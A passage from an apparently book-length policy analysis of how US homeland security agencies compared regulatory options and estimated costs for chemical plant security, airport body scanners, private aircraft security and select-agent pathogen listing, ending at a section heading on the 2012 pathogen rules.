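The process starts with a list of about 300 "chemicals of interest". A plant that holds more than a set amount of any of them must fill in an online questionnaire, called a Top-Screen, about the plant and its chemicals. The department uses the answers to decide whether the plant may be high-risk. According to Shea and Tatelman, this first screening was based on the possible consequences of an attack, not on its likelihood.

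Most plants leave the process at this point. The department assigns each remaining plant a preliminary tier, from 1 (highest risk) to 4 (lowest). The plant then carries out a vulnerability assessment, listing what an attacker might want, the threats it faces, its weak points, the resulting risk and possible countermeasures. The department uses the assessment to set the final tier.

Next the plant writes a site security plan to show how it meets eighteen standards, including guarding the perimeter, checking vehicles, preventing theft, vetting staff and protecting the computers that control chemical processes. If the plan looks satisfactory on paper, an inspector visits. The department then approves the plan and inspects again periodically. A plant that removes enough of its chemicals can ask for a new screening and may leave the programme.

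The tiers partly substitute for an incremental comparison, because they concentrate spending where an attack would do the most harm. They don't show where the line between two tiers should fall, or whether tier 4 plants should be in the programme at all.

The department's draft list of chemicals would have made many retail propane dealers report. The dealers objected, and in the final list of November 2007 the department raised the propane threshold to focus on industrial users, large consumers and bulk suppliers. It raised other thresholds too. In doing so it chose a weaker option over a stricter one, which Shea and Tatelman describe as an attempt to meet the objections.

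### How the department estimated the costs

The Department of Homeland Security chose its costing method with the deadline in mind. According to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), the published text of the rule, the department's analysts used readily available information and the judgement of staff who knew the industry. They borrowed their method from the Coast Guard, which had faced a similar problem in 2003 with a security rule for several thousand port facilities. The Coast Guard had sorted the facilities into 16 groups, estimated the costs for one "model facility" in each group and multiplied them by the number of facilities in that group.

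The department also estimated costs for 16 models, one for each combination of four plant groups and the four tiers. One group was plants where the main danger was theft of chemicals. The other three were plants where the main danger was a release, divided into large open sites, small open sites and enclosed buildings. Large open sites had at least 100 employees. The department assumed that they had five entrances to secure, small open sites had two and enclosed buildings had one.

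For each model, the analysts listed the equipment a plant might buy, such as fences, lights, cameras and alarms. They multiplied the price of each item by the number needed and by the percentage of plants they expected to buy it. That percentage was hard to estimate because performance standards let each plant decide how to comply, so the department had to guess what thousands of companies would choose.

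It also had to guess how many plants the rule would cover, and its best guess was 5,000, within a range of 1,500 to 6,500. With 5,000 plants, the present value of the costs, discounted at 7 per cent a year, was $3.6 billion for 2006 to 2009, the life of the original authority, and $8.5 billion for 2006 to 2015.

The department left changes in production out of these figures. It expected that some plants would find it cheapest to stop making a chemical or to use a weaker form of it, but said it could not predict how many, because such changes depend so much on the plant. It therefore estimated the cost of fences, lights and guards. This probably made the estimate too high, because a plant would normally change its process only if that cost less than guarding the old one. The estimate also left out the only response that would reduce the harm an attack could do as well as make the attack harder.

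### Benefits in words, and three columns that were not options

The department described the benefits but did not quantify them. It had good grounds for regulating, because a company bears only part of the harm if poison gas drifts over a town and so will tend to spend less on security than would be best for the country. A company that spends more than its competitors also puts itself at a disadvantage. As evidence of the danger, the department cited the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India, which reportedly killed about 3,800 people, and a Justice Department finding that the risk of terrorists causing a chemical release was real. It then explained how each standard would help. A guarded perimeter, for example, helps staff detect and delay intruders.

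Any perimeter standard helps to detect intruders, so these descriptions give no reason to prefer the chosen level of protection to a weaker or stricter one.

The department put a longer Regulatory Assessment in the rule's public docket. That document may compare alternatives, but two later official accounts of it do not mention a comparison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports on every major rule. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007) found that the department had met the procedural requirements. It repeated the department's cost figures and described the benefit as decreased vulnerability to attack. It also noted that the department had not had time to prepare an environmental impact statement.

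The other account is in the *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that later ran the programme. Its summary of the 2007 assessment includes the three-year costs below, in millions of 2007 dollars, discounted at 7 per cent.

| | 1,500 plants | 5,000 plants | 6,500 plants |
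|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 173 | 589 | 768 |
| Tier 2 | 289 | 961 | 1,252 |
| Tier 3 | 396 | 1,318 | 1,714 |
| Tier 4 | 169 | 562 | 730 |
| Screening and appeals | 128 | 132 | 134 |
| Total | 1,155 | 3,562 | 4,598 |

The three columns are guesses about how many plants the same rule would cover, rather than the weaker, preferred and stricter options that OMB asks for. From one column to the next, costs rise by almost the same proportion in all four tiers, whereas a decision to widen the rule would mostly have added plants in the lower tiers, where the cost per plant is lowest.

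The rows would have been more useful. Leaving out tier 4 would have saved $562 million over three years, or about a sixth of the total. The department therefore already had the costs it needed to compare a three-tier rule with a four-tier rule, but it had no estimate of the protection that the fourth tier would add.

The table also shows very little of the uncertainty. The central estimate is $1.36 billion a year, above the $1 billion threshold at which OMB asks for probability distributions. CISA's summary gives a range for the number of plants but not for the cost of securing each one, and the estimate of cost per plant turned out to be further off.

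### What the plants actually spent

Thirteen years later, CISA's economists replaced the guesses with data from the programme's first ten years. They counted 3,216 high-risk plants, 36 per cent fewer than the 5,000 originally estimated. They put the ten-year cost to the plants at $1.68 billion in 2017 dollars, 83 per cent below the original estimate of $9.84 billion, adjusted for inflation. The table breaks down the difference in millions of 2017 dollars.

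| Cost | 2007 estimate | 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Security equipment and guards | 6,126 | 112 |
| Site security officers | 2,322 | 953 |
| Vetting, training, drills and escorts | 977 | 458 |
| Online forms, assessments and plans | 401 | 115 |
| Inspections, records and other | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 9,838 | 1,682 |

Nearly three-quarters of the reduction comes from the first row. CISA's economists studied 1,418 approved security plans and looked for "planned measures", which a plant had promised but not finished installing. Only 854 of the plans, about 60 per cent, had any. The economists priced these measures using a government purchasing website and a database of construction costs. In the 2007 estimate, a tier 1 plant at risk of a release spent an average of $1.19 million on fences, gates and other perimeter controls. The new figure was about $23,000. Many plants already had fences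 and alarms, and others had found cheaper ways to meet the standards than the department had assumed.

The department had also overestimated the share of plants that would be in the programme because of a possible chemical release. It expected 62 per cent, but the true share was 24 per cent. The rest were there because someone might steal their chemicals, and the department had expected those plants to cost less on average.

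The actual number of plants fell within the estimated range of 1,500 to 6,500, but the cost estimates were far too high. If the ten-year estimate is scaled down in line with CISA's low case, 1,500 plants would have cost about $3 billion in 2017 dollars. The actual programme cost little more than half of that and covered twice as many plants.

Public comment had not revealed the error. Some commenters on the 2006 advance notice thought the department's figures were too low. The department reconsidered the figures, found that these commenters had offered little specific information, and kept the figures as reasonable approximations. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020), the notice that announced the new estimates, attributed the error to the six-month deadline. The department had little time to collect data on the security that plants already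 had, so it relied on expert judgement.

The error inflated some costs by a larger proportion than others, so it could change which option looked cheaper to an agency. The next table gives the average ten-year cost per plant in 2017 dollars.

| | 2007 estimate | 2020 estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | $7.00 million | $1.39 million | 80% |
| Tier 2 | $4.59 million | $1.20 million | 74% |
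| Tier 3 | $1.71 million | $0.42 million | 76% |
| Tier 4 | $0.60 million | $0.42 million | 30% |

In the 2007 figures, regulating a tier 1 plant cost almost twelve times as much as regulating a tier 4 plant. In the later figures, it cost a little over three times as much, and plants in tiers 3 and 4 cost about the same. The department had assumed that tier 4 plants would buy little equipment, so it had less equipment spending to overestimate for them. An official using the 2007 figures to decide whether to include tier 4 would have greatly underestimated the cost of regulating those plants relative to the others.

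### How far to trust the lower figure

CISA's economists may instead have counted too little, because they included only equipment that a plant still had to install when it submitted its plan. If a plant read the rule in 2007, built a fence in 2008 and filed its plan in 2009, the fence would add nothing to the total. CISA acknowledges that some plants may have spent money before they wrote their plans, and that it is unclear whether they installed existing measures in the normal course of business or in anticipation of the rule. The programme's data cannot show which, so the correct baseline is uncertain.

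The economists partly allowed for this. They left out the plants that planned to buy no equipment when they calculated the average equipment cost, then applied this higher average to all the plants in the programme. The main conclusion would still hold if plants spent ten times as much on equipment and guards as CISA estimated, because the total would be about $2.7 billion, 73 per cent below the original figure.

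Neither the original estimate nor the new one includes the government's costs. The department had spent about $595 million on the programme by 2014, more than a third of what CISA estimates the plants spent in ten years.

CISA's study did not try to estimate benefits, so it cannot show whether the rule was more worthwhile than it had seemed in 2007. Much of the saving arose because plants already had the fences and alarms that the department had expected them to buy, and the protection from that equipment is not a benefit of the rule. Where a plant met the standard by a cheaper method, the saving is real. CISA does not estimate how much of the saving came from each cause.

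### A risk model with errors in it

The programme had a poor reputation long before its costs came down. After a year-long investigation, Republican staff on the Senate's homeland security committee reported in 2014 that the department had yet to approve the security plans of 78 per cent of the plants in the programme, and that 99 per cent had never had a compliance inspection. GAO thought the department might need seven to nine years to clear the backlog.

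The Senate staff's findings on the risk model are the most relevant to the choice of options, because the model determined which plants the rule covered and how strictly. Any comparison between a wider and a narrower rule would have depended on it. In 2010 officials discovered a mistake in one of the model's formulas. About 100 plants should never have been in the programme, and the department took more than a year to tell those affected. In 2012 officials found that the model had left out population density around plants in Alaska, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and Guam. A review that the department commissioned, finished in late 2013, found that the model largely left out threat and vulnerability, two of the three usual components of risk. It also found that officials could not always explain the model's design, and one reviewer called the thresholds for regulation "spitballed".

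Plants also had to report themselves to the department. In 2013 a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, exploded, apparently by accident, and killed fifteen people. It held 270 times the reportable amount of ammonium nitrate, and the department had not known the plant existed.

The Senate staff also argued that the programme shifted risk elsewhere. A terrorist who wants chlorine and finds a chemical plant guarded can go to a waterworks, which Congress had exempted. Some companies parked railway tank cars full of dangerous chemicals just outside their own gates. The department counted more than 3,000 plants that had reduced their chemicals enough to leave the programme, and it presented this as a success, but it had not asked them why or how they had done so. Some may have switched to safer chemicals, while others may have ordered smaller deliveries more often and put more of the chemical on the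 roads. The department had left these changes in production out of its 2007 estimate because it could not predict them, and seven years later it still had no data on them.

The staff concluded that the programme was not reducing the risk of attack, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the department could not show a reduction. Plants that had installed locks and vetted their employees may well have been safer even if they had not been inspected. The complaint that compliance was largely paperwork, because many companies had secured their plants before 2007, is better supported. In CISA's later figures, equipment and guards make up only 7 per cent of the cost, and most of the rest is staff time.

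The staff suggested comparing each plant's security before and after it joined the programme. Such a comparison shows what each tier's requirements changed, so an agency could use it to choose between options.

### Renewal, lapse and the position in 2026

Congress kept the programme going despite these findings. It had renewed the authority each year after the original three years ran out, and in December 2014 it extended the programme for four more. The new law also let plants in tiers 3 and 4 comply by adopting specific measures from a list that the department had declared sufficient. Plants that did so could skip one stage of inspection. This option was close to a design standard, for plants that wanted certainty more than flexibility. In January 2019 Congress extended the programme by 15 months, and later extensions kept it running until July 2023.

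That month the authority lapsed for the first time. The House had passed a two-year renewal by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul blocked its quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). He argued that every company has its own incentive to protect its chemicals, and offered to let the bill through with an amendment against duplicate federal programmes. The department had answered the argument about incentives in 2007 by pointing out that a company bears only part of the harm from an attack. But it had never estimated how much more the rule made companies do than they would have done anyway, and CISA's retrospective had since suggested that, for fences and alarms, the difference was small.

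The industry wanted the programme back. Without it, companies could not check staff against the government's terrorist database. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks* reported that, four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that 36,000 employees had gone unchecked and 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals. Inspectors had missed hundreds of visits. CISA, which ran the programme, was counting what the programme would have done, and its figures don't measure how much the risk of an attack had risen.

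The chemical plant security programme was still lapsed in 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. If that is right, CISA has no authority to make the rule changes for which it prepared its new cost estimates.

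## Airport screening: comparing options after the choice was made

Congress fixed the form of the chemical plant rule before the economists started work, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of the Department of Homeland Security, decided on its own to use body scanners in airports. It had been running them for about five years when a court order led it to propose a rule on them and set out the alternatives for public comment.

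### From the first scanners to the final rule

A walk-through metal detector misses a bomb made of plastic explosive. A body scanner can find one because it detects objects hidden under clothing. TSA began installing scanners in 2008, and for two years they cost about $40 million a year. On Christmas Day 2009, a man with explosives in his underwear tried to blow up an airliner over the United States. Two weeks later, President Obama told the Department of Homeland Security to pursue better screening technology, and by 2011 the scanners cost $339 million a year.

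The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research centre that campaigns on civil liberties, wrote to the department about the scanners in 2009 and 2010, and then sued. On 15 July 2011 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) ordered TSA to hold an ordinary rulemaking, with a published proposal and a comment period. The court let TSA keep using the machines in the meantime.

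TSA took twenty months to publish the proposal, which appeared on 26 March 2013. While it was drafting, Congress required every scanner to show staff a generic outline of a person instead of an image of the passenger's body. The older X-ray models, called backscatter machines, could not do this, and all 247 were gone from airports by May 2013. The remaining machines use millimetre waves. By 2015 TSA still had not issued a final rule, and the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group, joined a petition asking the court to order the agency to issue one.

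TSA (2016) published the final rule on 3 March 2016. The rule adds one paragraph to an existing regulation. It allows TSA to screen passengers with scanners and requires the scanners to have the outline software. When the rule was published, about 793 scanners were in use at some 157 airports.

TSA estimated the cost of the scanners from 2008 to 2017. On its figures, 14 per cent of that cost had been incurred by the end of 2010, a few months before the court's order. The share rose to 46 per cent by the end of 2012, just before the proposal, and to 78 per cent by the end of 2015, just before the final rule.

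TSA nevertheless measured costs against the airports of early 2008, which had no scanners. This was the right baseline for judging the whole programme, because compared with the airports of 2013, a rule that let TSA carry on as before would have cost almost nothing. But an official deciding in 2016 whether to keep the scanners could not recover the money already spent, so they needed to compare only future costs and benefits.

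### The five options

TSA compared five ways of screening passengers. The table gives the advantages and disadvantages TSA listed for each, and the ten-year cost where it estimated one. The full impact analysis is in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Joint Appendix* (2016), a collection of documents filed in the later court case.

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages | Cost, 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
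| 1. Metal detectors only | No extra cost or privacy concerns | Misses non-metallic threats; fails to meet the President's 2010 instruction and a statute | None (the baseline) |
| 2. Metal detectors, then pat-downs of randomly chosen passengers | Thorough search for all kinds of item; uses existing detectors; little new equipment | Needs many more staff; more passengers touched; longer waits | $5,542 million |
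| 3. Metal detectors, then explosives swabs of randomly chosen passengers | Partly addresses non-metallic explosives | Misses non-metallic items that are not explosive; longer waits; cost of swabs and gloves | Not estimated |
| 4. Metal detectors, then scanners for randomly chosen passengers | Partly addresses non-metallic explosives | Main check still misses non-metallic items; cost of scanners | Not estimated |
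| 5. Scanners as the main check (chosen) | Finds metallic and non-metallic items; lower staff costs and faster queues than other options; may deter attackers | Cost of machines, staff and training | $2,146 million |

TSA estimated costs only for the scanners and the pat-downs. It described the swabs and the random use of scanners only in words, and said it had not prepared a break-even analysis for those two options because they would leave too much vulnerability to non-metallic threats.

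The comparison with pat-downs depends on how many passengers would get one. TSA assumed 80 per cent, which it believed was the lowest share that would reduce the risk acceptably, but it did not publish its reasoning. At that rate, pat-downs would have required 6,246 more full-time staff in 2015 than the scanners did. If cost is proportional to the number of pat-downs, patting down about 31 per cent of passengers would have cost the same as the scanners. TSA published no estimate for any rate below 80 per cent, although changing the strictness of a requirement is one of the simplest ways OMB suggests to create an alternative.

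TSA also gave two accounts of how well the pat-downs would work. Its impact analysis called them the only alternative with a similar level of screening to scanners. In its reply to comments, TSA said they would not provide the same level, because some passengers would not be searched. Either way, scanners were the better option at the 80 per cent rate, because they were cheaper and at least as effective. That comparison is sound, but it shows only that scanners were better than an expensive alternative.

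Swabs might have been a closer competitor to the scanners. A swab takes about 25 seconds and a pat-down 80. If the cost of pat-downs is scaled down in the same proportion, swabbing 80 per cent of passengers would have cost about $1.7 billion over the ten years, less than the scanners. This crude estimate leaves out the machines and supplies, but it shows that cost alone did not rule out swabs. TSA said scanners had lower staff costs than swabs but did not publish a figure for swabs.

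TSA's stronger objection to swabs was that they detect only explosives, while scanners also find ceramic knives and plastic bomb parts. But every attack in TSA's break-even analysis involves a passenger carrying explosives. TSA therefore assigned no value in that analysis to finding a ceramic knife, one of the main advantages it claimed for scanners over swabs.

No option in the table is stricter than the one TSA chose. One commenter asked why passengers did not have to go through both a scanner and a metal detector, and TSA did not answer directly. The options also do not vary the number of scanners. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker could look for an airport or lane without a scanner. TSA replied that it had limited resources and sent scanners to the airports at highest risk. That is a reasonable way to place 793 scanners, but it does not show whether 500 or 1,200 would have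 been better.

### Costs and the number of attacks to prevent

The undiscounted cost of $2,146 million includes $1,256 million for staff, $548 million for equipment and $307 million for training. TSA bears more than 98 per cent of the total. Passengers bear $29 million, which is the value of the time lost by people who refuse the scanner and wait for a pat-down.

The analysis came late, but it had better cost data than most. TSA estimated the annual cost at $296 million in the proposal. For the final rule, it estimated staff time from records of how long the machines had been running, and the figure fell to $205 million. The department's economists had no such records in 2007, when they guessed how many fences chemical plants would buy.

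TSA said it could not quantify the loss of privacy and described its safeguards instead. It expected about 280 million passengers to be eligible for scanning in 2015. If each would have paid even a dollar to avoid it, counting that loss would have more than doubled the cost that year. Few passengers refused the scanner (1.6 per cent at the peak in December 2010, and 0.9 per cent by January 2013), but those who refused got a pat-down, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how much passengers minded being scanned.

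The 2013 proposal had no break-even analysis, but TSA added one after commenters asked for it. In each of its five scenarios, an attacker sets off a bomb hidden on the body aboard a domestic flight, destroying the aircraft and killing everyone on board. The scenarios differ only in the aircraft. TSA valued each death at $9.1 million, assumed planes were as full as the 2014 average, and added the price of the aircraft and less than $1 million for the emergency response. It then divided the loss by the annual cost of screening.

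| Aircraft | Loss ($ million) | Scanners must prevent one attack every | Pat-downs must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | 4,811 | 23.5 years | 9.7 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | 2,791 | 13.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1,434 | 7.0 years | 2.9 years |
| Airbus A320 | 1,305 | 6.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | 1,075 | 5.3 years | 2.2 years |

In every row the scanners' interval is 2.4 times as long, simply because the pat-downs cost 2.4 times as much a year.

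TSA said its analysis understates the benefits because it leaves out deaths on the ground and damage to the wider economy. But if scanners stop only one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, such an attack on a Boeing 737-700 would have to happen about once every six months for the scanners to break even.

As evidence of the threat, TSA listed four plots involving non-metallic explosives: a shoe bomb in 2001, an underwear bomb in 2009, bombs in printer cartridges in 2010, and a second underwear bomb in 2012. None of the plots involved carrying a bomb through a checkpoint at a US airport. The first two bombers boarded in Europe, the cartridges travelled as cargo, and intelligence agencies obtained the fourth device before anyone took it onto a plane. The plots show that terrorists had turned to explosives that metal detectors miss, but they are much weaker evidence that scanners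 in US airports would prevent an attack every five years, or even every twenty.

### The classified study and the objections to it

TSA had a study of how far scanners reduce risk. The agency told the public that the "chance of a successful terrorist attack on aviation targets generally decreases" as it installs more scanners, and that the results were classified. It did not say by how much the chance falls, so the reduction could be a tenth of one per cent or a half. The statement also compares more scanners with fewer, so it doesn't help in choosing between scanners and swabs. TSA based its claim that scanners were the most effective technology available on laboratory and field tests of scanners and other methods, and it did not publish those results either.

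The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours limited regulation, objected that TSA already had data for 2008 to 2011 and should at least say how much lower the risk now was, or else supply a break-even analysis. Other commenters asked for a redacted version or a summary of the study. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that an agency can easily analyse risks and costs without revealing technical details or secrets about threats. They noted that independent scholars had already published such analyses, which found that scanners cost far more than their reduction in risk was worth, even if they worked well. (Mueller and Stewart had themselves published one of these.)

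TSA answered that its information on screening procedures was sensitive and that any policy decisions based on it would also remain classified. It offered the new break-even analysis instead, which met one of Mercatus's two requests. But the analysis includes no figure from the secret study, which was supposed to show how much risk the scanners actually removed.

TSA had good reason to keep some of the evidence secret. A list of the materials a scanner misses, or the parts of the body where it misses them, would help attackers. A single rounded range for the overall reduction in risk seems much less useful to them, and it would have let outsiders check whether the break-even figures were achievable. Publishing a range for each option might be risky if it revealed that one airport's methods were much weaker than another's, but TSA did not make this argument or explain why it could not release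 a summary.

The public evidence was about what scanners find. TSA reported that scanners had helped staff detect hundreds of prohibited, dangerous or illegal items since January 2010. Its examples included a plastic dagger inside a comb, a syringe of liquid and a loaded gun in an ankle holster. A metal detector should have found the gun, and none of the examples was a bomb. The department's inspector general had also tested checkpoints covertly, and in 2015 the Secretary ordered improvements in response. TSA's impact analysis mentions these tests in footnotes but doesn't give the results. EPIC drew on *Security Analysis of a Full Body Scanner* (2014), in which Keaton Mowery and other computer security researchers found ways to hide weapons from a scanner they had bought. It was a backscatter machine, a type that airports no longer used by the time of the rule.

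TSA also treated the absence of successful attacks as support for the scanners. One organisation had pointed out that there were also no successful attacks from US airports between September 2001 and the scanners' arrival. Because such attacks are so rare, their absence in either period is not strong evidence for or against the scanners.

The Mercatus Center also criticized TSA's comparison of options. In October 2013, its *Regulatory Report Card* gave the proposal 2 out of 5 for its treatment of alternatives, 2 for costs and 3 for benefits. Its comment on the rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, described the impact analysis as an attempt to justify a technology that TSA had already adopted. The comment did not claim that TSA had chosen wrongly, and said it was quite possible that scanners would have the highest net benefits once TSA had filled the gaps in its analysis.

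A privacy group, which TSA did not name, argued that metal detectors with swabs could be as effective as scanners and that TSA had not identified the scanners' weaknesses. EPIC later raised the swab option in its court filings. In response, TSA pointed to the lists of advantages and disadvantages in its analysis and repeated that swabs were less effective at finding non-metallic objects. Without the test results, neither side could show the public how large the difference in effectiveness was.

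Some commenters feared that people who disliked the scanners would drive instead of fly, and driving is more dangerous. TSA answered that there was no evidence of a significant effect on road travel. Yet in the same impact analysis, to illustrate the indirect harm that preventing an attack would avoid, TSA cited a study that attributed at least 1,200 additional road deaths to people avoiding planes after 9/11. Fear of another hijacking is a much stronger reason to drive than dislike of a scanner, so the two positions can be consistent. But TSA never estimated how many passengers stopped flying because of the scanners, so it had little basis for treating the effect as negligible.

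As with the chemical plant rule, GAO found that the agency had met the procedural requirements. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016), repeats the cost and break-even figures without assessing them.

### How the court reviewed the comparison

EPIC and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group, challenged the final rule in the D.C. Circuit, which had ordered TSA to write it. The *CEI Opening Brief* (2016) also lists the Rutherford Institute as a party. The petitioners argued that TSA had not given enough weight to privacy, had not properly answered the point about driving, and had not provided evidence that scanners were the best way to screen passengers. One petitioner also argued that the final rule differed too much from the proposal because it no longer guaranteed every passenger the choice of a pat-down.

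A federal court reviewing a rule normally decides whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", not which option is best. This mostly means checking whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and explained its choice rationally. Agencies can lose under this test. In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. In July 2011, a week after its first scanner ruling, the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule on the election of company directors because the Securities and Exchange Commission had assessed its economic effects badly. In that case, a statute required the commission to consider those effects.

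The D.C. Circuit was much more lenient with TSA. It upheld the rule in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), an unsigned memorandum of three short paragraphs. The judges thought none of the arguments warranted a published opinion. They held that, in the final rule, TSA had responded adequately to the objections, and that they should defer to its judgement on a matter of national security. They also found that TSA had raised the question of opting out in its proposal, so the change in the final rule was a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

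This answer covered both the alternatives and privacy. The judges did not discuss the options that lacked cost estimates, the 80 per cent assumption or the classified study, and they did not weigh privacy against security. The ruling therefore gives almost no guidance on how good a comparison of options has to be. Because it is unpublished, it also carries less weight as a precedent. Still, in practice it let TSA defend its choice with a list of advantages and disadvantages and evidence that it had not disclosed to the public.

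In its 2011 ruling on airport scanners, the court enforced the requirement that TSA take public comment. The order led TSA to publish a comparison of options, and the comments led to a break-even analysis. When the court ruled on the scanners again in 2017, it left the quality of that comparison to TSA's judgment.

### The Large Aircraft Security Program

TSA had made a fuller comparison of options in 2008, for a rule it never issued. Until then, most of the security rules that cover airlines had not applied to private and company planes. That October, TSA proposed to extend many of those rules to all aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds. Operators would have had to adopt a security programme, have their crews vetted, check passengers against terrorist watch lists through approved firms, and hire approved auditors to review their compliance. Some airports would also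 have needed new security programmes.

TSA expected this to cost $1.4 billion over ten years, discounted at 7 per cent. Its *Regulatory Evaluation, Regulatory Flexibility Analysis, Trade Impact Assessment, and Unfunded Mandates Determination* (2008) used an annual cost of $194.1 million to calculate the percentage by which the programme would have to reduce the risk of each type of attack to break even. It also plotted that percentage against the yearly probability of an attack without the rule.

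With an invented loss of $10 billion, the programme would have to remove 19 per cent of the risk if that probability were 10 per cent, and 49 per cent if it were 4 per cent. Such a curve shows which combinations of threat and effectiveness would justify the rule. TSA's later scanner table gives only the number of attacks the scanners would have to prevent, so readers must work out how common attempts would have to be.

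TSA also considered keeping the existing watch-list checks, using its own inspectors instead of private auditors, adopting one of two versions of a web-based system for checking passengers, and setting different weight thresholds. It estimated costs for the inspectors, the web-based systems and a higher threshold, and ran computer simulations to show how uncertain the programme's total cost was. The Mercatus Center's *Large Aircraft Security Program, Other Aircraft Operator Security Program* gave the analysis 38 points out of 60, with 4 out of 5 for alternatives, and called the break-even curves a potential best practice. It criticised the options as narrow because they were all variations on parts of the proposed or existing rules. Mercatus used different criteria for the scanner proposal, so that proposal's score of 2 is only roughly comparable with the 4 here, but the large aircraft analysis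 did include cost estimates for several more of its options.

Within a week, the National Business Aviation Association complained that a programme named for large aircraft would apply to very small planes owned by individuals and small companies (NBAA, 2008). That November, it announced that it and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association had obtained 60 more days for comments (NBAA, 2008). TSA received more than 7,000 comments. Most opposed the programme, arguing that it would add needless costs and put small operators and airports out of business, and that no statute specifically required it.

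The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy made a more detailed criticism. It asked TSA to reconsider whether its attack scenarios were appropriate and to study other forms of rule, such as a performance standard, a model security programme, or requirements that varied with the size of the operator or the risk. It also suggested a pilot test. These options were broader than those TSA had analysed, and studying them would have answered Mercatus's complaint that TSA had looked only at variations of its own plan.

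TSA considered a revised proposal that would have split the programme into several rules or changed the weight threshold, but never published one. Congress also became involved, according to *A Decade Later, TSA Officially Drops LASP* (2018), from the aviation trade publication AIN. TSA formally abandoned the programme in March 2018, more than nine years after proposing it. It said in *Large Aircraft Security Program, Other Aircraft Operator Security Program* (2018) that it had considered the comments, the costs and benefits in its preliminary analysis, and its work on other rules with deadlines set by Congress.

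The large aircraft programme would have cost about as much each year as the scanners, and TSA had compared options for it more thoroughly, yet only the scanner rule survived. The better explanation is who paid and what already existed. Aircraft operators would have paid about $1.1 billion of the programme's $1.4 billion cost, and they were organised to resist it. TSA paid for nearly all of the scanner programme from its own budget, could cite a statute that favoured such equipment, and had installed the machines before anyone could comment on the rule.

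## Dangerous pathogens: options as changes to a list and its tiers

TSA could choose between scanners, swabs and pat-downs. The two departments that regulate dangerous pathogens in laboratories have less freedom, because Congress told them to keep a list. Pathogens on the list are called select agents, and each is subject to a predetermined set of controls.

### What listing a pathogen does

In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001, and Congress tightened the system twice within a year. The USA PATRIOT Act restricted who could access select agents, and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 added safeguards (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques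 for Informing Select Agent Designation*, 2022). The departments issued interim rules in December 2002 and final rules in 2005.

HHS, through its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists agents that threaten people. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that threaten animals, plants or their products. The two departments share responsibility for "overlap" agents such as anthrax, which infects people and livestock. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, secure its premises, contain the agent safely, train its staff and keep records. The FBI checks the people who will have access. There were 236 registered organisations in July 2024, including 84 academic and 67 state ones.

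Both departments must review their lists at least every two years. By statute, HHS must consider an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the Secretary finds appropriate. It can add or remove an agent, change the amount of a toxin a researcher may hold without registering, or exclude a weakened strain. By the end of 2017, CDC had excluded 50 strains and 10 modified toxins. These exclusions give laboratories a reason to work with the safer versions.

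Since 2012 the departments have also been able to move an agent into Tier 1, a stricter class that President Obama ordered in 2010. Tier 1 covers agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the most potential to cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, keep monitoring them afterwards, and meet extra physical security standards.

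The statutory criteria measure how much harm an agent could do, but not how much the controls would reduce that harm. The reduction also depends on where else an attacker could get the agent. Securing a bacterium in American laboratories achieves less if it is common in livestock abroad.

Pillai and colleagues tried to make the listing decision more systematic. They gathered published data on more than 70 pathogens and scored each from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, including the death rate, ease of production and stability in air. A pathogen's total is a weighted sum:

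A = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₅w₁₅

Here each a is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance. In one version, the top five criteria counted three times as much as the bottom six, and the middle four counted twice as much as the bottom six. The study then plotted each pathogen by how easily someone could produce and spread it and by the consequences of an attack. It treated the corner where both were high as the region for select agents.

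The results agreed well with the existing list, although some pathogens fell close to any cutoff the researchers might choose. That agreement only weakly supports the list, because CDC's programme had chosen the experts who reviewed the scores. Pillai and colleagues did not consider financial or opportunity costs, and none of the 15 criteria covers how easily an attacker could find the pathogen outside a registered laboratory. Their method can rank pathogens by danger, but it can't show where in the ranking the cost of control begins to exceed the benefit.

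### The 2012 rules and their costs

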